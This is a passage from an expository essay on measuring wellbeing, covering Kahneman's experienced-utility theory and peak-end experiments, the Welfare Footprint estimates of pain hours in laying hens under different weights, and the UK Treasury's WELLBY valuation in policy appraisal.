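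None of this determines *v*, so somebody has to choose how to weigh intensity against duration. Mitrouchev describes how a planner could do it. If she judges that one minute of pain at level 5 is as bad as two minutes at level 3, then *v* must give a pain of 5 twice the weight of a pain of 3. Under the cardinality axiom, the minute at level 5 would be as bad as only 100 seconds at level 3. That axiom therefore replaces the planner's judgement with an assumption that the numbers people report already have the right spacing.

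How much pleasure it takes to offset a given pain also depends on *v*. Suppose an evening brings one hour of pleasure and three hours of hangover. By the integral, the evening was worth having only if the pleasure was on average more than three times as intense as the hangover, after conversion by *v*. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction compare intensities and ignore durations.

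Because the integral adds up moments, it ranks a long enough oyster life above Haydn's if each year of the oyster's life has any positive value. But Kahneman and his co-authors assume a maximum duration, so a steep enough *v* could keep Haydn's life ahead within that limit.

### Film clips and colonoscopies

People don't seem to judge an experience afterwards by adding up how they felt at each moment. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed participants sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about 120 seconds with similar content, and each participant saw the short versions of half the films and the long versions of the rest. Participants moved a knob to show how they felt while watching, and afterwards they rated each film as a whole.

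The average of the most intense moment and the last moment best predicted the later rating. This average had a correlation of .77 with the ratings of pleasant films and .69 with the ratings of unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for it, the correlations between rating and duration were only .06 and −.02. Psychologists call the first finding the peak-end rule and the second duration neglect.

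Participants may have interpreted a question about their overall discomfort as one about the worst moment. To check, the researchers asked another group to help choose unpleasant clips for a videotape so that future viewers would suffer as little as possible. Duration made no difference to this group's rankings either, although choosing shorter clips is an obvious way to reduce suffering.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount. This rating had a correlation of .67 with the peak-end average and .03 with the length of the procedure, even though procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. One patient whose procedure lasted 8 minutes and ended painfully had a worse memory of it than another whose procedure lasted 24 minutes and ended more gently.

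The doctors also neglected duration. How long a procedure lasted was almost unrelated (.05) to whether they thought afterwards that the patient should have had more anaesthetic, so duration neglect isn't only a failure to remember one's own pain.

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried to use the peak-end rule to improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the ordinary group. Patients in the extended group later rated the whole procedure 4.4 for discomfort, against 4.9 in the ordinary group.

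This is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory, but weaker evidence that patients remembered a larger total of pain as smaller. The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and patients in that group happened to report slightly less pain earlier on, though the difference was not statistically significant. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 99 for the ordinary group and 97 for the extended one. Giving the same person both experiences is a better way to test whether people will prefer more pain to less.

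### Cold water

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues gave 32 male students two cold-water trials in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. Half the students had the short trial first. The experimenters then told each student he would have to repeat one of the trials and let him choose which.

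Of the 32 students, 22 (69 per cent) chose the long trial. Nobody trying to minimise pain would have done so, because it contained everything in the short trial plus 30 more seconds of discomfort. Of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts when the ending is no better. When the experiment was repeated without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

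In the main experiment, average pain among the 21 students whose pain eased fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. Rounder numbers make it easy to see how the two rules differ. Here pain is a positive number, so a lower score is better.

| Episode | Sum over seconds | Peak-end average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds at 8 | 480 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, then 30 seconds at 4 | 600 | 6 | 6.7 |
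| The same again, then 10 minutes at 1 | 1,200 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Adding milder pain to the end of an episode increases the total pain but lowers the peak-end average. Someone trying to minimise that average would therefore always extend the short episode, and could keep people in mild pain for a long time without worsening the score.

The axioms about neutral periods and monotonicity are enough to show that the students' choice was a mistake. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial leaves its total utility unchanged. Making those seconds painful, as they were in the long trial, cannot raise the total. This argument doesn't require an exchange rate between intensity and duration or depend on separability, so most of the objections to the integral don't apply to it.

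The experimenters called the choice a mistake. They doubted that any student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to stay in the slowly warming water. When people compare written descriptions of such episodes, they almost always pick the shorter one. One student, after comparing how long the two trials had lasted, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

The experimenters also thought that the students knew the long trial was longer but failed to use the information. Only 17 of the 32 students had it right, while six said the long trial had been the shorter one and nine noticed no difference. Forgetting may therefore account for some of the choices. But Schreiber and Kahneman found a similar preference when people heard unpleasant noises one straight after the other, which left them much less time to forget. People tended to prefer ten seconds at 78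 decibels followed by four at 66 to the ten seconds at 78 alone.

### How far the peak-end rule extends

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from research on the peak-end rule. Peak-end scores had a correlation of .58 with later evaluations, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. In the trial with 682 patients, too, average pain correlated more strongly with the later rating (.56) than either the worst moment (.44) or the final minutes (.33) did separately.

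Duration neglect is therefore better established than any special role for peaks and ends. The cold-water results fit both a peak-end average and a plain average, because adding mild pain to severe pain lowers both. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, peak and final levels of discomfort during a demanding mental task each helped to predict what people remembered, while the total did not. Which average people use hardly matters for deciding whether memories can stand in for total utility, because neither average measures the total.

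The experiments that Kahneman and his co-authors reviewed were short, left people with nothing to do but endure or watch, and never mixed pleasure with pain. Later research suggests that these limits matter:

- Mah and Bernstein (2019) repeated an earlier experiment with small, simple pleasures and found little sign of the peak-end rule in children or adults.
- Ganzach and Yaor (2019), in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect*, considered experiences that are partly pleasant and partly unpleasant. Because people remember bad things better than good ones, they predicted that the ending would matter more, and the peak less, for how much pleasure people remember than for how much displeasure.
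- Back and his co-authors (2025) report that the effects on judgements of well-being depend on how researchers word the question and on whether a "peak" is a moment, a day or a week.

Peaks and ends may matter less over longer periods. According to a review of earlier findings in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, they predict evaluations less well after several weeks, when people rely more on general knowledge about the event. When people in three national samples judged a whole day, the best predictor of their judgments was an average that weighted each part of the day by how long it lasted, and they largely ignored the ending. Since most people are awake for about the same number of hours each day, this average ranks days almost the same way as the sum. Remembered utility may therefore be a reasonable proxy for total utility over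 a day but a poor one over a medical procedure.

### Order and the shape of a life

Separability is the most disputed axiom. Mitrouchev gives an example in which the order of two activities seems to matter a great deal. John plays football and then has a beer, rating the football 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it 5 and the football −3, because he is running around with a full stomach, for a total of 2.

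Kahneman and colleagues anticipated examples like this. They agree that whether someone would enjoy a strenuous walk in the afternoon depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. But separability is a claim about moments of feeling, not about activities. Reversing the feelings in John's better afternoon would give a 7 followed by a 6, which still totals 13. The worse afternoon has a lower total because John feels worse during it. On this view, the rating of each moment must already include any fatigue, anticipation or relief that other moments cause.

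Kahneman later defended the point with another example, which Mitrouchev recounts. A man unexpectedly wins $500 and then $10,000, and suddenly dies. It was better for him to win the smaller prize first, because he would hardly have enjoyed it after the larger one. But suppose we know only that he had two pleasures before he died, one much greater than the other. Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first.

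The reply works, but it makes total utility much harder to use. A planner can't measure the utility of a beer once and add it to every plan that includes a beer, because the planner has to predict how each activity will change the feelings that accompany all the others, including activities years later. Even a medical procedure is not self-contained, since a colonoscopy may affect whether the patient agrees to the next one. Mitrouchev suggests requiring episodes to be far enough apart in time that they don't affect each other. That would make it safer to add up values measured separately, though some events, such as a bereavement, affect almost everything that follows.

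Some philosophers think the shape of a life also matters. Many people would say that a life that begins in misery and ends in contentment is better than one with the same moments in the opposite order, but the integral is the same for both. If the person takes comfort in how far she has come, that comfort is a feeling, so her ratings should already include it. The dispute is about lives whose totals are equal even when the ratings include all such feelings. Anyone who still prefers the improving life values something that nobody feels at any moment. A hedonist can reasonably say that this isn't part of happiness, while a pluralist can count it as another good.

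Kahneman and colleagues leave that dispute open, saying their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". Someone who thinks a life of artistic struggle was worth more than its pleasures can accept every theorem and still deny that total utility is the right measure of that life.

The theory also weights all times equally, whereas economists usually allow people to give less weight to later events. Kahneman and his co-authors reply that a person chooses at a particular time, but the total for an episode isn't an evaluation from any particular date. Mitrouchev objects that someone may have personal reasons to weight her hours differently. She might care more about the evening, when she plays with her cat, than about the morning, when she drags herself out of bed for work.

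Derek Parfit's example of Future-Tuesday Indifference makes this kind of weighting look less reasonable. A man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. The woman with the cat does have a reason to prefer her evenings, because they are more pleasant. But her ratings already include that pleasure, so giving the evening hours extra weight for it would count it twice.

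### Experience or memory

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, raised the moral problem of whether a doctor should cause a patient slightly more pain so that the patient remembers less. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments create no serious dilemma. The extra minutes are a loss if judged only by how the patient feels during the examination. The better argument for them is that a patient with a less unpleasant memory may come back for another examination, which could find a cancer early.

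The evidence for that benefit is weak. Redelmeier and colleagues followed their patients for a median of 5.3 years and found that 53 per cent of the extended group had another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the ordinary group. That difference could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after they adjusted for the patients' medical histories, their reasons for the examination and what the doctors had found.

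Memories can also be pleasant or painful. Kahneman and Sugden suggested in 2005 that one might see a life as an accumulating stock of good and bad memories, more like a photograph album than a film. Mitrouchev goes further, proposing to judge a person's welfare by remembered utility. But the integral already includes the moments in which people remember things. In the cold-water example, the extra half-minute adds 120 points of pain. If the better memory spares someone more than 120 points of later unpleasantness, the long trial has the higher total utility once the evaluator counts those later moments. An evaluator who scored the memory directly would have to approve of the longer trial even for someone who never thought about it again.

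Mitrouchev also considers returning to choices as the measure of welfare. He cites Akay and colleagues, who found that British households' preferences were similar, on average, to their reported well-being. That makes choices a convenient proxy in ordinary circumstances, but not a reliable one for decisions about repeating painful episodes, because people make those decisions from memories that leave out duration.

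Kahneman came to doubt that total utility was the right goal. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that "people don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He had concluded that they want to be satisfied with their lives, which depends on the story they tell about their lives. This is a serious objection if what is good for a person is getting what they want. A hedonist can reply that people may also want the longer cold-water trial, which hurts just as much whether or not they want it.

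## Hours of pain in laying hens

A hen can't report how much she hurts from one moment to the next, as the students in the cold-water experiments could, so researchers have to use her injuries, behaviour and living conditions to infer how much she suffers. The scientists Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim developed a method for this called the Welfare Footprint, and laying hens were its first large test. In their work, "pain" means any state that feels bad, including hunger, fear and boredom as well as the ache of a broken bone.

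Most laying hens live in conventional cages, which give each bird less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. Furnished cages add a little space, a nest and perches. An aviary is an indoor system without cages. The researchers wanted to know how much pain a hen avoids by living in an aviary instead of a cage.

### From harms to hours

The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates each housing system separately, in six steps:

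1. List the main harms, such as broken keel bones (the keel is part of the breastbone), wounds from pecking, and having no nest.
2. Divide each harm into phases, such as the hours just after a fracture and the weeks of healing.
3. For each phase, assign a probability to each of four intensities of pain.
4. Multiply each probability by the length of the phase.
5. Multiply the result by the share of hens that suffer the harm.
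6. Add up the hours across all the harms, keeping the four intensities apart.

The intensities depend on how far the pain disrupts what an animal does:

- *Annoying* pain is easy to ignore most of the time and doesn't change her routine.
- *Hurtful* pain is on her mind most of the time. She still eats and forages, but probably less, and stops doing things like dustbathing.
- *Disabling* pain takes priority over nearly everything and rules out any enjoyment.
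- *Excruciating* pain, such as that of scalding, is normally intolerable even for a few seconds.

In a hypothetical example, the first phase of a wound lasts 10 hours, with probabilities of 60 per cent for Disabling pain and 40 per cent for Hurtful pain. The wound then takes 100 hours to heal, with probabilities of 20 per cent for Hurtful pain, 70 per cent for Annoying pain and 10 per cent for no pain. A wounded hen therefore has, on average, 6 hours of Disabling pain, 24 of Hurtful pain and 70 of Annoying pain. If 30 per cent of the flock get such a wound, hens in the flock average 1.8, 7.2 and 21 hours respectively.

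Researchers choose the probabilities by checking how well each piece of evidence, such as behaviour, physiology or whether painkillers help, fits each intensity. A probability of 60 per cent may mean that the researchers are unsure, that hens differ, or both. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* page explains that researchers can rarely separate the two with the available data. It also concedes that nobody can yet check such estimates against direct evidence of what an animal feels.

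Keeping the intensities separate avoids only some of the choices involved in adding up pain. Averaging over the flock still treats one hen with 100 hours of Hurtful pain as equal to 100 hens with one hour each. And if a hen has two Hurtful pains during the same hour, the standard calculation counts two hours.

### What the hours are

*Welfare Footprint Project*, a 2021 summary of the findings, reports that an aviary spares each hen an average of 275 hours of Disabling pain, 2,313 of Hurtful pain and 4,645 of Annoying pain compared with a conventional cage. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* puts these reductions at 63, 57 and 70 per cent. A hen experiences about three minutes of Excruciating pain in every system. These figures imply roughly the following totals over a hen's laying period.

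| | Annoying | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cage | 6,650 hours | 4,050 hours | 430 hours | 3 minutes |
| Aviary | 2,000 hours | 1,740 hours | 155 hours | 3 minutes |

The reported reduction compared with a furnished cage is 1,410 hours of Hurtful pain and 4,065 hours of Annoying pain. Someone who cared only about Disabling pain or worse would see no benefit in these two figures.

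The totals are central estimates, and their components have wide intervals. The average hen in a conventional cage spends an estimated 63 hours in Disabling pain from broken keel bones, with an interval of 44 to 83 hours. Some inputs are also weak. The Welfare Footprint Institute notes that prevalence figures may come from farms that agreed to take part in studies, from experiments unlike commercial farming, or from old data. Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it in a web tool that accompanies the Institute's 2021 book, *Quantifying pain in laying hens*.

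It is hard to tell whether the totals are too low or too high. The researchers call them minimums because they left out many harms. But the caged hen's hours add up to more than 11,000, and sixty weeks of laying contain only 6,720 waking hours at 16 a day, so many of the pains must overlap. Schuck-Paim and Alonso, in *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare*, expect a strong pain to reduce or eliminate an animal's attention to a weaker one. If they are right, adding the hours overstates what the hen feels.

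No published estimates have replaced the 2021 hours yet, but new ones are being prepared. Alonso and Schuck-Paim set out the full method in a 2025 preprint, which is under review at *Animal Sentience*, according to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Welfare Footprint Framework*. More than 60 poultry scientists are contributing to the institute's forthcoming book, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, which will cover 140 kinds of experience from hatchery to slaughter.

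### Why there are four totals

In Stevens's terms, the hours form a ratio scale but the intensities are only ordinal. Disabling pain is worse than Hurtful pain, but nothing in the definitions implies how much worse. The Institute sees no scientific basis for converting one intensity into another and leaves the conversion to users, who may hold different moral views.

If one housing system has fewer hours of pain than another at all four intensities, it comes out better whatever positive weights a user picks. Aviaries nearly meet this condition when compared with conventional cages, with far fewer hours at three intensities and about the same at the fourth.

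When one option has more hours of milder pain and the other has more hours of severe pain, the Institute suggests calculating the weight on severe pain that would make the two equally bad. Suppose birds have 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain in one system and 5 hours of Disabling pain in another. The systems are equally bad if Disabling pain is 200 times worse than Hurtful pain. Someone who thinks 200 is too high should conclude that the system with 1,000 hours is worse. This method is useful when the weights are uncertain, because it is often easier to tell that a number is too high than to name the right one.

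One reader, commenting on *Short agony or long ache*, the project's article on intensity and duration, was not content with this and wanted a sentence that donors and campaigners could quote, such as "this reform cuts suffering by 40 to 60 per cent". Calculating such a percentage requires weights, and people who quote it are unlikely to mention them.

### Three sets of weights

A hypothetical second reform illustrates how much the weights matter. It leaves the hen in her conventional cage but spares her two of her three minutes of Excruciating pain. Assume that it costs as much per hen as the aviary, and that the aviary does not change Excruciating pain.

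An hour of Annoying, Hurtful, Disabling or Excruciating pain could count for 1, 2, 3 or 4 points respectively under near-linear weights, or 1, 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points under steep ones. A lexical view puts Excruciating pain first and uses the milder kinds only to break ties.

| Weights | Caged hen | Aviary hen | Saved by the aviary | Saved by the invented reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linear (points) | 16,040 | 5,945 | 10,095 | 0.13 |
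| Steep (points) | 140,150 | 84,900 | 55,250 | 33,333 |
| Lexical (minutes of Excruciating pain) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The aviary beats the cage in all three rows. On the lexical view, the two systems tie at three minutes of Excruciating pain, so Disabling pain decides the comparison. The aviary removes 63 per cent of the pain with near-linear weights, but only 39 per cent with steep weights. This percentage is an average of the reductions at each intensity, weighted by how much that intensity contributes to the caged hen's score. If Excruciating pain contributes almost nothing, the percentage must lie between 57 and 70, whatever the other weights are. It falls below that range only if the three minutes of Excruciating pain make up a large part of the score.

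The aviary is better than the invented reform with both sets of numerical weights, but worse on the lexical view. If the other steep weights stay the same, the two reforms are equally good when Excruciating pain is about 16,600 times as bad as Disabling pain.

Real decisions can depend on ratios of this size. *Short agony or long ache* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, 2024) discusses chickens raised for meat. Some slaughterhouses stun birds with a weak electric current to avoid damaging the carcass, and the average bird stunned this way has about 70 seconds of Excruciating pain. Lameness gives the average fast-growing bird about 54 hours of Disabling pain and 224 hours of Hurtful pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute calculates that Excruciating pain would have to be about 3,000 times worse than Disabling pain for better stunning to take priority over reducing lameness, even if the Hurtful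 hours counted for nothing. If they counted as much as the Disabling hours, the ratio would be over 14,000.

A ratio of 16,600 makes one second of Excruciating pain as bad as about four and a half hours of Disabling pain. Many people would probably accept a second of scalding to escape an afternoon and evening in which they could enjoy nothing, which suggests a lower ratio. But the same ratio makes ten minutes of scalding as bad as about 115 days of Disabling pain, and some of those people might choose the 115 days. No fixed weight per hour is consistent with both choices.

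### When a label decides the result

The weights also magnify any mistakes in classification. About 324 of the caged hen's 430 Disabling hours come from behavioural deprivation, such as having no nest. If the researchers had classified those hours as Hurtful instead, the caged hen would have about 106 hours of Disabling pain, fewer than the aviary hen's 155, which come mostly from broken keel bones. The aviary would still be better unless an hour of Disabling pain were at least 54 times as bad as an hour of Hurtful pain. Someone who ranked Disabling pain lexically above Hurtful pain would then have to prefer the cage.

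The estimate for Excruciating pain is even more sensitive to small probabilities. Giving those 324 hours a one per cent chance of being Excruciating would add more than three hours to a total of three minutes. With the steep weights, that would add over three million points and make everything else in the table negligible. If researchers have no evidence about a state, the Institute's rule is to assign 20 per cent to each category, including no pain. One hour in such a state would add 12 minutes of Excruciating pain, four times the average hen's total. The Institute says it has never had to use the rule, but it shows the risk of combining steep weights with small, poorly supported probabilities.

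A lexical ranking can also depend on tiny differences. The website *Improving hen welfare* reports that an aviary spares a hen 36 seconds of Excruciating pain. This is exactly one hundredth of an hour, so the difference may only reflect rounding. If a later estimate gave the aviary one second more Excruciating pain than the cage, a strict lexical ranking would favour the cage, despite its extra 275 hours of Disabling pain.

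### Adding pleasure

The Institute now also measures pleasure, in hours of Satisfaction, Joy, Euphoria and Bliss. A hedonist needs to consider both pleasure and pain to judge whether a life is worth living. The Institute does not assume that the two belong on one scale, and it leaves open how much pleasure would make up for a given amount of pain.

Suppose that an aviary hen has 3,000 hours of pleasure, an invented figure, and that each hour cancels one hour of Hurtful pain. With the near-linear weights, she has 6,000 points of pleasure and 5,945 of pain, so her life is just worth living. With the steep weights, she has 30,000 points of pleasure and 84,900 of pain, so her life is not worth living, even though the exchange rate between pleasure and Hurtful pain is the same. We can therefore be fairly confident that the aviary is better than the cage without knowing whether the hen's life in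 it is good.

For anyone who maximises total happiness, whether to breed more hens or fewer depends on whether the average hen's life comes out slightly above or slightly below zero. The method also leaves out pleasure and assigns no negative value to death, so a farmer could reduce the hours of pain per hen by killing her sooner. A legal limit on hours of Disabling pain per bird, one of the uses that the Institute proposes, would reward early killing unless the rule also took account of the length or quality of the hen's life.

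### Is there a common unit?

Knutsson (2016) explains that adding happiness and suffering into a net total requires a zero point and a single unit that works for both in different individuals. For example, if Ann suffers twice as much as each of Ben, Chloe and Diana is happy, the sum is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the group is happy on balance. Economists mostly deny that a common unit exists, although Knutsson cites some exceptions, including Yew-Kwang Ng, who defends one on evolutionary grounds.

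A neutral point is easier to define than a common unit for pleasure and pain. An hour in which a hen feels neither good nor bad is a clear idea, and the Institute records it as no pain or no pleasure. But the neutral point doesn't determine how a unit of pleasure compares with a unit of pain. Someone could double every pleasure score and leave the pain scores unchanged, and the neutral point would still be zero.

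The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, building on an idea of Edgeworth's, proposes the smallest perceivable step as the unit. The size of a pleasure or pain is the number of these steps between it and neutral. Tännsjö also counts steps that people notice only indirectly. If someone can't tell state A from B, or B from C, but finds C worse than A, then B must lie between them. The proposal treats pleasure and pain alike.

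Knutsson raises three objections. Fish can't report which differences they notice, and neither can hens. A person who reports that one state is just noticeably more unpleasant than another may already be judging how bad the states are. And if Adam notices twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob, he may be better at telling his feelings apart, without suffering twice as much. Tännsjö accepts that beings with finer sensibility count for more, and thinks a hedonist should welcome this. Knutsson's third objection still seems strong, because counting steps measures how finely someone tells feelings apart, and we have to assume that noticing more steps means suffering more.

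Measuring pleasure and pain with brain scans would raise the same problem, because someone would first have to decide which brain activity amounts to twice as much suffering as another.

### Can pleasure outweigh agony?

A symmetric hedonist thinks that a pleasure and a pain of equal size cancel out, however large they are. Everyday choices support this. Derek Parfit, quoted by Knutsson, gives the example of a climber who endures intense cold for a sublime view. People also drive to concerts, although each drive carries a small chance of a crash and terrible burns. If avoiding agony always came first, they ought to stay at home whenever that was safer. The hedonist can also apply Ryberg's argument about small steps to pains. By that argument, if pleasure can outweigh a mild ache but never agony, there must be two nearly identical pains somewhere in between, only one of which pleasure can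 outweigh.

The suffering-focused case starts from what agony is like. The Institute places Excruciating pain at the point where many people would choose to die rather than endure it. A concert-goer who accepts the risk of burns isn't in pain when she decides, and people may be as bad at imagining extreme pain as they are at remembering how long a pain lasted. The climber who endures the cold also gets the view, but a hen that dies of an infected wound gets nothing from the mild contentment of a thousand healthy hens. And a being in agony urgently needs it to stop, while one in a neutral state doesn't need more pleasure.

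The hedonist can reply that agony distorts judgement too, since someone in agony might give up years of a good life to end a minute of it. She can also say that a suffering-focused evaluator who adds up hours of pain faces the same complaint about compensation, because sparing a million hens a slight ache doesn't compensate the one left in agony. The evaluator can answer by giving priority to the worst-off, but then has to either accept the tiny differences and sharp boundaries of a lexical ranking or give severe pain a very large weight, which enough mild pain could still outweigh.

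The disagreement is partly about whether pleasures that a being never feels can compensate it, and partly about whether to trust the judgement of someone in agony or of someone calmly comparing agony with other things. Measuring hours of pain more precisely wouldn't settle either question.

### Fact or value judgement

Some people claim that hens, or all wild animals, have more suffering than happiness. Knutsson doubts that this is a factual claim, though it sounds like one. He doesn't believe that happiness and suffering come in quantities with enough structure to be added together, and he thinks that people who disagree about the balance are probably expressing different views about which lives are worth living. Thomas Hurka describes an objector who holds a similar view, that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good.

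If this is right, the dispute between the symmetric hedonist and the suffering-focused evaluator is hard even to state. Suppose one person thinks an agony is 100 times as large as a joy and only size counts, while another thinks it is only 10 times as large but pain matters 10 times as much as pleasure. They would make the same choices, and we could tell their views apart only if we could measure size without judging value. This is partly why Tännsjö wants well-being to be an empirical notion.

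Parfit takes a middle position. He agreed that "greater" is a normative word here, since a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither. But he thought such judgements, though very imprecise, can often be true. So even if net happiness is a value judgement, some answers may still be better than others. Knutsson goes further and infers that the judgement is subjective, which needs a separate argument about whether there are any truths about value.

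His doubts apply most strongly to claims about the net balance of pleasure and pain in whole populations. They apply much less to the comparison between an aviary and a cage, which requires no zero point, no measure of pleasure and, for most weights, no exact exchange rates between levels of pain.

For harder cases, Knutsson describes two ways to proceed. An evaluator can learn as much as possible about two outcomes and then judge which is better as a whole, or she can assign numbers that openly express her values and do the arithmetic. The writer Brian Tomasik does the latter: "It's my party, and I'll use the numbers I want to." An advantage of using numbers is that the result can surprise the person who chose them. Someone who picks the steep weights because agony seems very bad may find that three minutes account for more than half of an aviary hen's pain, and may then revise either the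 weights or her judgment about the hen.

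## Life satisfaction in British government appraisal

Unlike the Welfare Footprint Institute, which can leave the choice of weights to its readers, a government deciding between a youth programme and a flood barrier has to choose some weights itself. Since 2021, the British finance ministry has recommended doing this by estimating how much a policy changes people's life satisfaction and converting the change into pounds.

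### A unit of satisfaction

Each year the Office for National Statistics asks about 300,000 people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses this question to define the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, as one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

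Officials calculate a programme's WELLBYs by multiplying the change in life satisfaction by its length in years and by the number of people affected. A programme therefore produces one WELLBY if it makes one person half a point more satisfied for two years, or ten people a tenth of a point more satisfied for one year. Officials also discount future changes by 1.5 per cent a year, so a point gained in 30 years' time is worth about 64 per cent of a point gained now.

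HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices and suggests repeating the calculation with £10,000 and £16,000. The value is the same for rich and poor people, for gains and losses, and for people whose life satisfaction starts at 2 or at 8.

### Where the £13,000 comes from

The lower figure of £10,000 is based on the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. British officials already valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, equivalent to £70,158 in 2019. People with no health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8 on average. If a life no better than being dead scores 1, a QALY is worth seven points of satisfaction for a year. One point for a year is then worth £70,158 ÷ 7, or £10,023.

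The score of 1 is a compromise based on conflicting evidence. In one small British study, people were indifferent between living and dying at a score of around 2. HM Treasury thought this might be too high, because many more people report scores of 2 or below than take their own lives. Using 2 would have raised the value of a WELLBY to £11,693, and using 0 would have lowered it to £8,770.

The higher figure of £16,000 comes from the relationship between income and satisfaction. If a given percentage rise in income adds the same amount of satisfaction at every income, satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of income. By one estimate, each unit of log income adds 1.25 points on a scale from 1 to 7. HM Treasury multiplies this by 11/7 to convert it to the 0 to 10 scale, which gives 1.96. For someone with average earnings of £30,673, an extra pound adds 1.96/30,673 of a point, so a whole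 point is worth £30,673 ÷ 1.96, or £15,649.

The conversion between scales is also open to question. It uses the numbers of possible answers, eleven and seven, but there are only ten steps from 0 to 10 and six from 1 to 7. Multiplying by 10/6 instead would give about £14,700. The calculation also ignores the possibility that one person's pay rise makes their neighbours less satisfied.

The recommended £13,000 is the midpoint of the two rounded figures. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* gives ease of use as one of the criteria for choosing the method, and multiplying by a constant is easy.

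Officials are supposed to update the figure for inflation and economic growth. If real income per head rises by 10 per cent, the value of a WELLBY rises by about 13 per cent on top of inflation. The method still dates from 2021. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) reports that she pointed to the 2021 guidance and said February's new edition of the Green Book, the government's general manual for judging spending proposals, had reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing.

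### A youth programme

One example appraisal in the guidance covers a programme that combines volunteering with training for work for 10,000 unemployed young people. Evaluations of a similar summer programme found that it raised life satisfaction by 0.4 points. HM Treasury assumes that the effect lasts a year, that only 40 per cent of participants finish, and that the programme gets an extra 200 people into work.

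A job pays each of them £10,456 a year more than they received in state benefits. Officials multiply this by 2.4, because an extra pound is worth more to people with low incomes. Having a job also adds 0.46 points of life satisfaction, beyond the effect of the income.

| Benefit | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from finishing the programme | 4,000 × 0.4 × £13,000 | £20.8 million |
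| Satisfaction from having a job | 200 × 0.46 × £13,000 | £1.2 million |
| Extra income, weighted | 200 × £10,456 × 2.4 | £5.0 million |
| State benefits saved | 200 × £6,600 | £1.3 million |
| Total | | £28.3 million |

The guidance gives no cost for this programme. If it cost £25 million, it would be worth doing at £13,000 per WELLBY. At £10,000, the benefits would be only £23.3 million, less than the cost. The programme would also fail if the 0.4-point effect lasted six months instead of a year, since the benefits would then be £17.9 million. (These totals leave out any reduction in crime, which officials value separately, and any benefit to the participants' families, for which HM Treasury found no suitable British evidence.)

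The appraisal also allows outcomes to be compared without converting them to pounds. If finishing the programme is worth 0.4 points for a year and having a job is worth 0.46, then 23 people finishing the programme count for as much as 20 people having a job, leaving aside the pay. Similar calculations are made in real evaluations. The Scottish Government, for example, has used the WELLBY to value moving people from unemployment into work.

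Officials can avoid putting a price on satisfaction if it is the only benefit they are comparing. HM Treasury gives the example of two support programmes for patients. One costs £2,000 per person and raises satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, while the other costs £550 and raises it by 0.55. The cheaper programme costs £1,000 per WELLBY and the more expensive one over £3,000. But the more expensive programme raises satisfaction more, so a price still helps officials decide whether the extra benefit is worth the money. The additional 0.08 points cost £1,450, or about £18,000 per WELLBY, which is more than the highest of the three recommended values.

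According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government does not choose projects solely by the ratio of benefits to costs, and officials must also consider risks, effects on different groups and benefits that they cannot express in money.

### Satisfied or happy?

There are at least three reasons to doubt life satisfaction scores, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) distinguishes them. A survey question may fail to capture what matters, people may use the same scale differently, and the steps on the scale may not all be the same size.

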